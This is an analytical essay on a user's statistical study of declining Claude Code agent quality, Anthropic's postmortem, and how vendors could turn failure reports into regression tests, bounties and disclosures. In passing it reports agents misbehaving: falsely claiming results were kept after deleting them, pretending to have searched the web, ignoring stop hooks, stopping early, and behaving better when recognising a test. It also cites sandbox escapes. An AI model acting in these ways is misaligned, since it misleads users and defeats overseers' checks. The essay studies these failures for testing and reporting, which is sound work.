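Vanik could have checked the zero count by running the finished script over the closing messages in his old session files. Until 23 March the hook fired about 1.5 times per 1,000 tool calls. His percentages imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in the good period, so the same rate would have produced about 25 hits. Finding none in that test would have been strong evidence that the agent had changed.

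### Estimating thinking that nobody could read

Thinking text began to disappear from Vanik's session files on 5 March, and by 12 March it was gone. Each block still carried a signature, an opaque string that Anthropic's documentation shows beside the thinking text in the model's response. Vanik had 7,146 blocks with both, and in those the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. He used the signatures to estimate how long the missing text was. His published figures imply a fixed conversion:

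estimated characters of thinking ≈ 0.378 × characters of signature

A median signature of 988 characters, for example, becomes about 373 characters of thinking.

The idea is ingenious, and it probably works for blocks like those he fitted it to. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it also works for redacted blocks, because those blocks have no text to compare. Median block length also doesn't measure total thinking, since a model that reasons in many short bursts between tool calls may think as much as one that reasons at length before starting.

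Vanik's most important result hardly needs the proxy.

| Period | Estimated median thinking per block |
| :- | :- |
| 30 Jan–8 Feb | about 2,200 characters |
| Late February | about 720 |
| 1–5 March | about 560 |
| From 12 March, all text hidden | about 600 |

The thinking text shortened most in February, weeks before it was hidden, when all of it was still in the files and he could measure it directly. Its length barely changed after that, even as the text was being hidden. This weakens the analysis's opening claim that hiding the text "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality.

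Vanik also suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to server load, but the hourly figures give no good reason to suspect this. The median signature length varied 2.6-fold between the best and worst hours of the day before the text disappeared, and 8.8-fold afterward. The wider spread comes from two hours with very little data, 1 am (13 blocks) and 6 am (50 blocks). Without them, the later spread is also 2.6-fold. The analysis also wrongly names 5 pm as the worst hour, at 423 characters, although its own table has lower values for 7 pm and 9 pm. Longport, a financial news site, repeated the error, giving 423 for the worst hour and 373 for the second worst.

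### More agents and missing logs

Vanik's workload grew around the date he uses to separate the good period from the bad, which makes the two hard to compare. In February, by his account, he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of IREE. In early March, encouraged by the results, he increased this to between five and ten or more sessions across ten projects. His requests peaked on 7 March, the day before the dividing date. Judging by his percentages, his agents made about five times as many tool calls a day after 8 March as in the good period.

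That alone would raise any raw count, such as the hook's hits. Rates per edit or per 1,000 tool calls don't rise automatically with the number of agents, but they can change with the kind of work and how closely somebody watches. Once the agents started failing, Vanik went back to supervising single sessions. Interrupts peaked at 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls in the last days of the log, but a person watching one agent will stop it more often than a person who has left ten running.

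The extra agents can't explain the whole decline, because reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before he added them.

The 80-fold increase in API requests from February to March is the weakest of the headline figures because the February logs must be incomplete. They contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally triggers at least one request and often dozens. Vanik acknowledges that his January logs are incomplete because Claude deleted them, but he attributes part of the increase after February to wasted work by a careless agent. His estimate that the cost of this usage rose 122-fold also depends on the February logs.

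### A report by the model under complaint

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis, as Vanik states in its first line. If the model's work had become careless, this analysis would presumably suffer too, which is a reason to check the arithmetic. It has errors that a careful analyst would have caught. Besides the mismatched hook totals, the weekly table marks 1.7 reads per edit as the lowest value when a later week has 1.6. The counts aren't wrong just because a model produced them, and anyone with the session files could redo them.

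Some of the striking percentages also rest on very small counts. The word "simplest" became 642% more common in Vanik's prompts, based on a rise from four uses to 19. Agent Hypervisor then reported the 642% as an increase in the model's responses. The model's own use of the word rose only from 2.7 to 4.7 per 1,000 tool calls.

The analysis ends with a first-person note in which Claude describes its decline and asks Anthropic to restore its ability to think. The note deserves no weight as testimony, because Claude was reading log files as any other analyst would, and it admits in the note that it can't tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking. The passages in which Claude called its own work lazy after a complaint deserve no weight either, because they are replies to an accusation, like the Replit agent's story about panicking.

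The note also wrongly attributes all the logs to Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February, so an earlier model must have produced the January sessions. The week beginning 26 January has by far the highest ratio of reads to edits, at 21.8. Vanik doesn't separate his sessions by model, so nobody can tell how much of the February decline came from switching to a new one. Recording the model's name with every session would have made this quick to check.

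### Cherny's reply

The issue reached Hacker News, a forum for programmers, on Monday 6 April. Hacker News' *Issue* shows that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied there about four hours later. He thanked the people who reported the issue for the depth of their analysis but disputed its central claim. He wrote that hiding the thinking text was "a UI-only change" that affected neither the thinking nor the budget for it.

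Vanik's data support Cherny on this, since the estimated length was about the same before and after the text disappeared. Cherny also described two other changes as deliberate. One was adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason. The other was a lower default for reasoning effort, the setting that trades depth of thinking against speed and cost.

So Anthropic agreed that two things had changed in the direction Vanik suspected, and defended both. A day later it reversed one of them.

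### Anthropic's three causes

On 23 April Anthropic published its postmortem. The first cause was the reduction of the default effort from high to medium on 4 March, which Anthropic made because long thinking at high effort sometimes made the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic decided that the loss of quality was worth accepting. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. It restored high effort on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

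The second cause was a bug. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a session's text, called a cache, to avoid processing it all again on every turn. The copy expires after an hour without activity, so the next message takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports Cherny's extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens (pieces of words) in its context, where one message after a break would use up a large part of a customer's allowance. On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by removing old thinking once, when a user resumed an idle session, but the code removed it on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of a tool call, the code removed even the reasoning behind that call. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had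 chosen its actions. Each removal also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers ran out of their allowance early.

This bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it. One changed message handling and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers couldn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

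The third cause was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic shipped it with a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final reply. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is easy to miss without many test tasks. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

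None of the three causes involved the model's weights. Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected, so developers who used the same models through another company's harness should have noticed no change. In this sense, the issue's title was correct to attribute the problem to updates to Claude Code, while many users complained that the model had become less intelligent.

The three changes also affected different users on different dates. Someone who never left a session idle would not have been affected by the second. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

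### The two timelines

| Date | Vanik's log | Anthropic |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Early February | Long thinking blocks, over five reads per edit | Releases Opus 4.6 during the month, with high default effort |
| Mid to late February | Thinking down by two-thirds, about three reads per edit | No fault reported |
| 4 March | No clear change in thinking length | Lowers default effort to medium |
| 5–12 March | Thinking text disappears | Display change only, according to Cherny |
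| 8 March | First hook hits | Already investigating complaints |
| 25 March | Last hook hits | |
| 26 March | | Ships the caching bug |
| 1–2 April | Log ends, Laurenzo files the issue | |
| 7 April | | Restores high default effort |
| 10 April | | Fixes the caching bug |
| 16–20 April | | Ships and removes the word limit |

Claude Code had become worse for some users, as the log recorded, and the amount of thinking the model did was worth examining. Anthropic also assumes, in describing the first fault, that more thinking generally produces better output. The symptoms in the issue match Anthropic's three causes, and InfoQ says they "align closely", but the symptoms began too early. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week of February to 3.2 in the last week of the month, and thinking blocks became two-thirds shorter, all before 4 March.

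Even the lower default effort, the one cause active for most of March, had no visible effect on the thinking lengths, which were about 560 characters at the start of March and 600 later on. Vanik may have set the effort himself, in which case the new default wouldn't have changed his sessions. He doesn't record the setting, so his log can't show whether Anthropic's first fault affected him.

The caching bug overlaps with only the last seven days of the log and can't have caused any of the recorded hook hits, which stop the day before it shipped. Some measures got worse at the end of March, including the agent's reversals, which rose to 26.6 per 1,000 tool calls. That would fit an agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning. But the bug may never have reached these sessions if the display change that suppressed it was the same one that hid Vanik's thinking text, which Anthropic doesn't specify.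 The word limit came two weeks after Laurenzo filed the issue, so the log couldn't have captured its effects.

The February decline is therefore still unexplained. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, which Cherny had defended as deliberate, and Anthropic hasn't counted it among the faults. The new model, the way it allocates thinking and a change in Vanik's work are all plausible causes, and they may have acted together. Someone could have separated the first two from the third by running a few tasks from early February many times each on both the old and new models, with the effort fixed. Laurenzo and Vanik had the tasks, and Anthropic had the old versions, but neither side seems to have published such a test.

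### What the issue changed

Anthropic restored the higher default five days after the filing and one day after the Hacker News thread. The timing suggests a response to publicity, and the issue may well have tipped the decision. But users had been complaining about the lower default since shortly after it shipped, and Anthropic had already tried several times to make the setting more visible. Anthropic attributes the reversal to feedback "from more customers", which could include Laurenzo and many others.

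There is less reason to think that the issue led Anthropic to the caching bug. The analysis does not mention idle sessions, and almost all of its data predate the bug. Anthropic spent "over a week" searching for the bug. If that search ended with the fix on 10 April, it had begun by about 3 April, before the Hacker News thread.

Anthropic thanks people who used the `/feedback` command, which sends a report from inside Claude Code, and those who posted "specific, reproducible examples online". It doesn't name issue #42796 among the reports that helped. The issue was public and specific, but it contained no task that an engineer could rerun. Its statistics could show Anthropic that an expert customer was having problems, but to find a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity, engineers needed a session in which it had happened.

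Anthropic's handling of complaints did further damage. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had cleared old thinking to save money and that "latency" was an excuse. The postmortem discusses cost from the customer's side, mentioning a lower price for resuming an idle session and allowances that last longer at medium effort. But Anthropic also told Fortune that computing power was scarce across the industry, so it had its own reason to economise.

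### The promised remedies

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce the model's capability would get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. The company also reset every subscriber's usage limits and set up an account on X to explain product decisions.

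The rules for system prompts address the third fault directly and would probably have caught it, since a broader set of evaluations did catch it once somebody ran one. The remedies fit the other two faults less well. Choosing the default effort required judging how much quality users would give up for speed, and more tests of quality wouldn't have settled that. A gradual rollout might have settled it, if Anthropic had listened to the first group of users. Engineers missed the caching bug even on the public version, and the list of promises includes no test for sessions resumed after a break.

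Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers ran it on the changes that introduced the caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug as long as it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew about. Anthropic doesn't mention how many false alarms the reviewer raised on harmless changes.

Vanik had asked Anthropic for other changes: to disclose how much thinking users get, offer a subscription tier with guaranteed deep thinking, report the number of thinking tokens in each response, and monitor signals like his hook across all users. Anthropic partly met the first request by promising to explain its decisions. It also raised the default effort for everyone, and set it even higher on Opus 4.7. In the postmortem, it promises neither the token count nor the monitoring. The token count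 would have been the most useful to outsiders, because it would have replaced the signature proxy with a direct measurement. Counting phrases across all users is riskier, because the hits might have fallen just as the agent's work got worse. The word limit of 16 April made closing messages shorter, which left fewer phrases to match.

Most of the promises concern work inside Anthropic, and nobody outside seems to have checked whether the company kept them. Users can examine the system prompt more easily, and one Reddit user disputed Anthropic's account of it. According to InfoQ, the user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April and wrote a hook to counteract them. InfoQ takes the hook's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the hook targeted five habits at once, there was no comparison group, and the instructions the user quoted aren't the 25-word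 and 100-word limits that Anthropic said it had removed. Comparing the prompts in the versions before and after the fix would settle the dispute.

Within days of the postmortem, a user complained in a *Tell HN* thread on Hacker News that Opus 4.7 was ignoring a hook that told it to run tests before stopping. When challenged, the model's reply said it would follow the hook, but a few turns later it ignored the hook again. This is one person's experience with both a new model and a new version of the harness, so it can't show whether Anthropic's remedies worked. It does show a limit of Vanik's hook, which could make the model take another turn but couldn't make it run the tests, and which never checked the second attempt to stop.

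## How a failure record can enter a vendor's testing and training

Unlike Laurenzo's issue, the invented record of the deleted results includes a task that an engineer can rerun. A vendor could use it to write a lasting test and develop a fix, but each stage depends on particular fields of the record.

### From the record to a test

Someone at the vendor must first decide how urgent the report is and who should handle it. The severity fields help them judge urgency by showing that the loss took two days to repair and stayed inside one organisation. The harness version and the two folder paths indicate that the report should go to the engineers who maintain the shell tool. The poor record of the same event has neither path, so it would probably go to the team that trains the model.

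Reporting forms often fail to ask for such details. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location (because laws differ) and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The worked record has all of these details except the location.

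Next, an engineer tries to make the failure happen again. The `reproduction` field supplies the dummy project and the forced time-out. Without them, the engineer would have to run ordinary sessions and wait. If a failure occurs with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, then

P(at least one failure in n sessions) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

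n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

where the approximation holds for small p. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions therefore needs about 3,000 sessions.

| Situation | Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A rare failure | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Sessions with a deletion on version 3.8.2 | 2.6% (1 in 38) | 113 |
| The dummy project with a forced time-out | 60% (6 in 10) | 4 |

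The two higher rates come from small samples, but even if the dummy project's true failure rate were 30%, the engineer would need only nine runs. Someone who looked for the rare failure in 100 ordinary sessions would have a 90% chance of missing it.

Once the failure occurs reliably, the engineer removes parts of the project, keeping each removal only if the failure still occurs. The steps before the deletion, listed in the `context` field, show which parts must stay. Without this list, the engineer might remove the slow command that causes the time-out, and the failure would disappear.

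A bug that causes failures only some of the time can seem to disappear by chance. If the true failure rate is 60%, four runs in a row will be harmless about 2.6% of the time. An engineer who tests 20 cuts that make no difference, running each four times, would have about a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one of them mattered. Eight runs per cut reduce that chance to about 1%.

A model may also recognise a small, tidy project as a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort sessions into real use and evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of sessions from each kind of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called `solution.py`.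 Recognising the test hardly matters for the restarted shell, where the tool applies a correct command to the wrong folder. If the model itself had disobeyed an instruction, the test should keep the user's own wording and ordinary file names.

The vendor can then add the reduced project to its regression suite, the tests it runs before each release. The test needs a result that a program can check. From the `outcome` field, the vendor can tell that `/project/output` should still exist after the run. A test that relied on the agent's closing message would wrongly pass, because the agent claimed to have kept the results. Tests like this would help most where a vendor's existing tests are mostly attacks, as InjecAgent's are.

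The vendor also has to decide how many failures are too many. For the deleted results, the rule could be ten runs with no deletions, since version 3.8.1 met that standard and a bug with a 60% failure rate would almost never pass. For a task that a sound version gets wrong 5% of the time, the same rule would block about 40% of good releases. The vendor can tell which kind of task it has from the older version's results.

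### Finding the change and fixing it

Version 3.8.1 passed and 3.8.2 failed, so the cause is probably among the changes between them. Without results for both versions, the vendor might have to search months of releases. Suppose 3.8.2 contained four changes: a new way of restarting the shell, a line in the system prompt, a shorter summary format and a lower default reasoning effort. An engineer can make four builds of 3.8.2, each leaving out one change, and run the test ten times on each build.

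Removing the changes one at a time finds any change that the failure requires. It won't find the cause if two changes can each produce the failure alone, because removing one leaves the other. The engineer can catch that case by starting from 3.8.1 and adding the changes one at a time, but this misses a failure that needs two changes together. OpenAI suspected such a combination when GPT-4o began flattering people. An engineer could test all 16 combinations of four harness changes in 160 runs. For changes to training, each combination might require training another model.

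If removing the new restart code stops the deletions, the fix belongs in the harness. The tool could return to the previous folder after a restart, or include a message in its output that the folder has changed. Ten clean runs would be weak evidence that the fix works, because a failure that occurs in 26% of runs would still be absent from all ten 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs.

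A vendor could instead add a line to the system prompt, such as "always check the current folder before deleting", which is quick but affects every other task. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions to prompts changed how well models followed instructions, cited sources and kept to a strict data format, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. The paper recommends running the whole suite before any prompt change, then giving the new version to 5–10% of traffic for a day or two and rolling it back if the results get worse. The trial can catch problems that the suite misses, but its error rates and user feedback won't reveal a deletion that nobody has noticed yet.

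Training is the better remedy when the model had the instruction, the tool used the right path and the model deleted the results anyway. The field `instruction_in_last_prompt` matters most here, because without it the vendor could spend weeks training a model to obey an instruction that the harness had removed. One record is too little to train on, so the vendor would have to write many variants with different folders, tools and wording, and keep some out of training to test whether the model also behaves correctly on cases it hasn't seen.

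A vendor may not be able to use customers' sessions for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company doesn't train its models on code or prompts that commercial customers send to Claude Code unless they choose to provide them. A vendor can use a public dummy project instead if its author permits it.

### Detecting a small general decline

New training can fix one failure and make the agent slightly worse at other work. A small decline of this kind takes far more runs to detect than the folder bug. Suppose the old version completes 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. The usual formula for the number of independent trials per version is

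n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. A two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons where nothing has changed, sets z₁ to 1.96. A power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, sets z₂ to 0.84. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,755

The vendor needs roughly 3,750 trials of each version, or 7,500 in total, to detect a drop about as small as the one that led Anthropic to remove its word limit in April.

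Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Some tasks are easy for both and others defeat both, and these say nothing about which version is better. Only the tasks with different results count. If d is the share of such tasks, the number needed is

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.03²)]² / 0.03²

| Share of tasks on which the versions differ | Tasks needed | Total runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
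| 10% | about 870 | about 1,740 |
| 20% | about 1,740 | about 3,480 |
| 43% | about 3,760 | about 7,520 |

In the top row, the new version would fail about 57 tasks that the old one completed, and complete about 30 that the old one failed. The bottom row shows what to expect if the two versions' results on a task were unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. Agents behave differently from run to run, which raises the share of tasks on which the two versions' results differ, but averaging several runs of each task restores some of the saving.

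Repeating a few tasks doesn't replace testing a varied set. A vendor that runs 75 tasks 50 times each gets a precise result for those 75 tasks from its 3,750 runs, but still knows little about the other work customers bring.

### Where a developer can send a record

A vendor can use a failure record in testing and training only if the record reaches the right people. Researchers Longpre and colleagues interviewed often didn't know that reporting channels existed or which one applied to their case. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and their forms have between seven and 53 fields. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several vendors has to complete a different form for each.

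The form that Longpre and colleagues built in response has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess or submit. The answers determine the later questions. The reporter can then download the completed report as a structured file or send it to several vendors and registries at once. The form accepts every kind of flaw, including those without an attacker, following *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but the form's effect on how many flaws people report, or how fast vendors fix them, remains untested.

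A formal channel can also protect the reporter. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates, rules of engagement for people who test AI systems, and a safe harbour, which promises to protect researchers who act in good faith. People who deliberately provoke failures may need that protection, though someone whose own agent deleted a folder seldom does. Longpre and colleagues also call it essential.

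Vendors' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, mostly concern attacks. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March is the most open to other failures. It accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, even without an attacker, if the harm is plausible and material. A report that an attacker's text hijacked an agent qualifies only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. OpenAI sets no such threshold for other harmful actions, but a reporter would struggle to demonstrate a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions.

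Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with the model's content and responses, including hallucinations, and gives an email address for safety concerns instead. A false report of passing tests would presumably be excluded too. The restarted shell is a bug in code, but a bug that destroys a user's files by accident may not count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a separate scheme that pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful questions about biology. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still encourages people to report them.

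The `/feedback` command is the more natural route for reporting an ordinary failure in Claude Code. It sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and can open a public GitHub issue. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for five years. The command is off by default for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

Reporters shouldn't wait long, because both the vendor's and the user's copies of the evidence may be gone after 30 days. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for that long, and Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after the same period unless the user changes the setting.

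Some channels also restrict publication. Anthropic's public bounty asks researchers not to discuss a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. Members of its jailbreak scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved flaws. The delay makes sense for an attack that others could copy, but it would do little good for an accidental deletion, because other users need the warning.

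### Tests built from real traffic

Vendors may have little need for public records, because they already hold far more sessions than outsiders will ever write up. In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

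When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts on the types of disallowed content where they could. There, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

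For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would be the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, and they have since removed some of those differences.

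Coding agents are harder to simulate because the next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. The forecasts excluded traffic from Codex, the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. In a separate trial on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff, a second model generated the tools' responses, with access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. Another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. Even so, a simulated shell might not reproduce the real shell's restart in the wrong folder.

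A large sample can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The formula for rare failures gives about a 10% chance that it would appear.

A vendor that has built such a system doesn't need public records to find out how often its chatbot misbehaves in common ways. Outsiders can't estimate this as accurately, but they can come closer than one might expect. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. They caution that a public substitute for agents' sessions would need to be validated separately.

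### What outsiders can add

Public records are more useful for information that the vendor's logs don't contain. The graders in OpenAI's study judged the model's last reply. If a user discovers the next morning that a folder is gone, they may never return to that session, and the transcript would end with the agent's assurance that the results were safe. In the worked record, the reporter compared the disk with a backup. Some business customers also arrange for the vendor to retain nothing, so after a failure only they have the evidence.

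A public record can let one vendor test for a failure found in another vendor's product. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect them all. Any company with a shell tool could run the public dummy project to see whether its own tool restarts in the wrong folder. Running the same model in several harnesses would help show whether the model or the harness is at fault.

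Outsiders can also check a vendor's account of its own failures. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of troubling behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties made them public. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders' records seldom show that across all users either, but they can establish that an incident happened.

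### Duplicates, fakes and unusual users

Public reports create extra work because many can describe the same failure. A bug that angers 50 users may produce 50 records, and sending one report to several registries could multiply them. Kumar and colleagues had to merge many duplicates when they compiled their registry. A shared identifier prevents most of this work, but a vendor should still keep the later reports, because a second user's log may contain a detail that the first one lacked. Anthropic pays a bounty only for the first report that it can fully reproduce. That is a fair rule for payment, but it gives a second user little reason to come forward.

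Anyone can now generate a convincing false report in seconds. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are theoretical or mistaken, and it requires a working proof of concept. A dummy project meets this requirement because the vendor can run it, but the hash of a session log does not, because a reporter can just as easily hash an invented log. A competitor could also produce a genuine failure under conditions that customers never encounter, which is a good reason to ask for the denominator of the failure rate.

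Honest reporters can mislead too if their work is unusual. Vanik counted "should I continue?" as a failure, but Lemkin wanted his agent to ask. A vendor that trained its agent only on records from users like Vanik might make it more dangerous for users like Lemkin. The vendor can reduce this risk by using public records to find kinds of failure, then checking its own traffic to see how common each one is among its customers.

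### Leaked tests and hidden symptoms

Once a test is public, its text may end up in the data used to train later models. A model could then learn to avoid the folder in this particular project but still make the same mistake elsewhere. To detect this, the vendor can keep private variants with different names and a different cause of confusion. If a new model passes the public test far more often than the private ones, the public test was probably in its training data. Reporters could instead send the project only to the vendor, but then other companies couldn't use it. Leaks into training data matter less for a harness bug, such as a shell that restarts in the wrong place, because memorising the test doesn't fix the bug.

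A fix can also remove the sign of a failure without removing the failure. If a vendor penalised every phrase on Vanik's list, the model might still stop early but no longer announce a "good stopping point". The experiment on penalising talk of cheating, which Ezell and colleagues cite, had a similar result. The vendor should therefore judge the fix by something the training didn't target, such as whether a test command ran.

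The earlier example of a hook that flagged 400 of 2,400 sessions shows how large the error could be. The reviewer's samples implied about 368 failures in total, including those the hook missed. Suppose that after a fix the hook flags only 50 of the next 2,400 sessions, a fall of 88%, and 36 of those are genuine failures. The reviewer then reads 100 of the 2,350 unflagged sessions and finds failures in 14, which implies about 329 missed failures, or 365 failures in total. The samples are small, but the best estimate is that the agent fails about as often as before.

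## What happens when disclosure is left to the vendor

Developers can only publish records of failures they have seen. Vendors also run their own agents in tests and in training, and nobody outside the company has the logs. When one of these agents does damage, the public depends on the vendor to notice, investigate and report it.

### The Agent Incident Ledger

Manifold Security, a start-up, has tried to measure how long disclosure takes. Its Agent Incident Ledger covers 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action its operator had not intended. They include sandbox escapes and attacks through software components that other programs depend on. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), companies took a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose an incident. Manifold's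 median is 20 days when counted from the day companies discovered the incidents.

It would be natural to conclude that a typical incident went unnoticed for 50 days, but medians don't subtract like that. Here are three invented incidents with the same two medians:

| Invented incident | Days unnoticed | Days from discovery to disclosure | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 65 | 20 | 85 |
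| C | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 10 | 20 | 70 |

In this example, the median incident went unnoticed for only ten days, so slow detection may account for much of Manifold's 70 days or for little of it. The remedy depends on which is true, because a publication deadline doesn't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed.

The disclosures also left out most of what an investigator would need. They gave the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents (seven of the 59), and a full account of the root cause for 24%. Manifold counts 92% of the "core details" about the agents' setup, such as the system prompt and reasoning settings, as missing or incomplete. No company had published a transcript or a log of the agent's actions. Another vendor turning one of these disclosures into a test would have to guess at the setup, as Wang and colleagues did when they rebuilt incidents from public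 reports.

Manifold benefits if companies appear to know too little about their agents. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) reports that the company sells AI detection and response tools and in April launched a product for mapping how agents' components interact. Manifold also chose which details count as core. But the incidents were already public, so a sceptic can check the ledger's entries against the disclosures.

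A more serious limitation is that the ledger can't include incidents that companies never disclosed. The median of its 59 delays is the 30th shortest. If there were 20 more incidents that never came out, the median of all 79 would be the 40th shortest, which could be well over 70 days. Recent entries also tend to have short delays, because an incident from August 2026 can appear in a list drawn up in early October only if the company disclosed it within about two months. A chart of delays by month could therefore show an improvement even if companies had become no faster.

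### What an issue tracker can show

Vendors also learn about failures from users. On a public issue tracker, anyone can see when a user reported a problem and whether staff replied. One developer grouped the open Claude Code problems on Anthropic's tracker into 12 clusters. In a copy of that list from 28 May 2026, the developer counted more than 400 issues and nearly 12,000 reactions, such as thumbs-up, and claimed that Anthropic had fixed none of the 12.

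The developer sells a monthly newsletter about these problems and has planned editions on unfixed clusters for months ahead, so the claim of neglect needs checking. Much of it can be checked against the list.

More than half of the reactions are on two feature requests. One, with about 5,400, is for Claude Code to read `AGENTS.md`, a file format for standing instructions that several rival agents share. The other, with about 1,200, is for a way to use several accounts at once. Both requests may be reasonable, but neither is a failure that Anthropic has declined to investigate.

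The list also makes some problems look older than they are. It dates issue #6235, the main request for `AGENTS.md`, to April 2025, which would make it 13 months old. But GitHub numbers issues in the order people open them, and the list places both #5140 and #6850 in August 2025. Issue #6235 must also date from that month, so it had been open for about nine months. Seven of the 12 clusters first appeared in May 2026, so Anthropic had had less than a month to fix them.

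Anthropic had responded to some of the problems. Five of the six issues about Claude Code's terminal display carry an official label, and three of those are also labeled "oncall". In another case, a user found that version 2.1.150 could fetch text from Anthropic's servers and insert it into the system prompt. Anthropic replied the same day that it sometimes experiments with changes to the prompt. Two settings switch the mechanism off. The list still counts the cluster as open because users have no record of what text their agent received.

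The worked record gave the system prompt only as "vendor default for 3.8.2". If the vendor can add text from its servers, two people with the same version may have different prompts. Neither can find out afterwards which one they had, so only the vendor could fill in that field.

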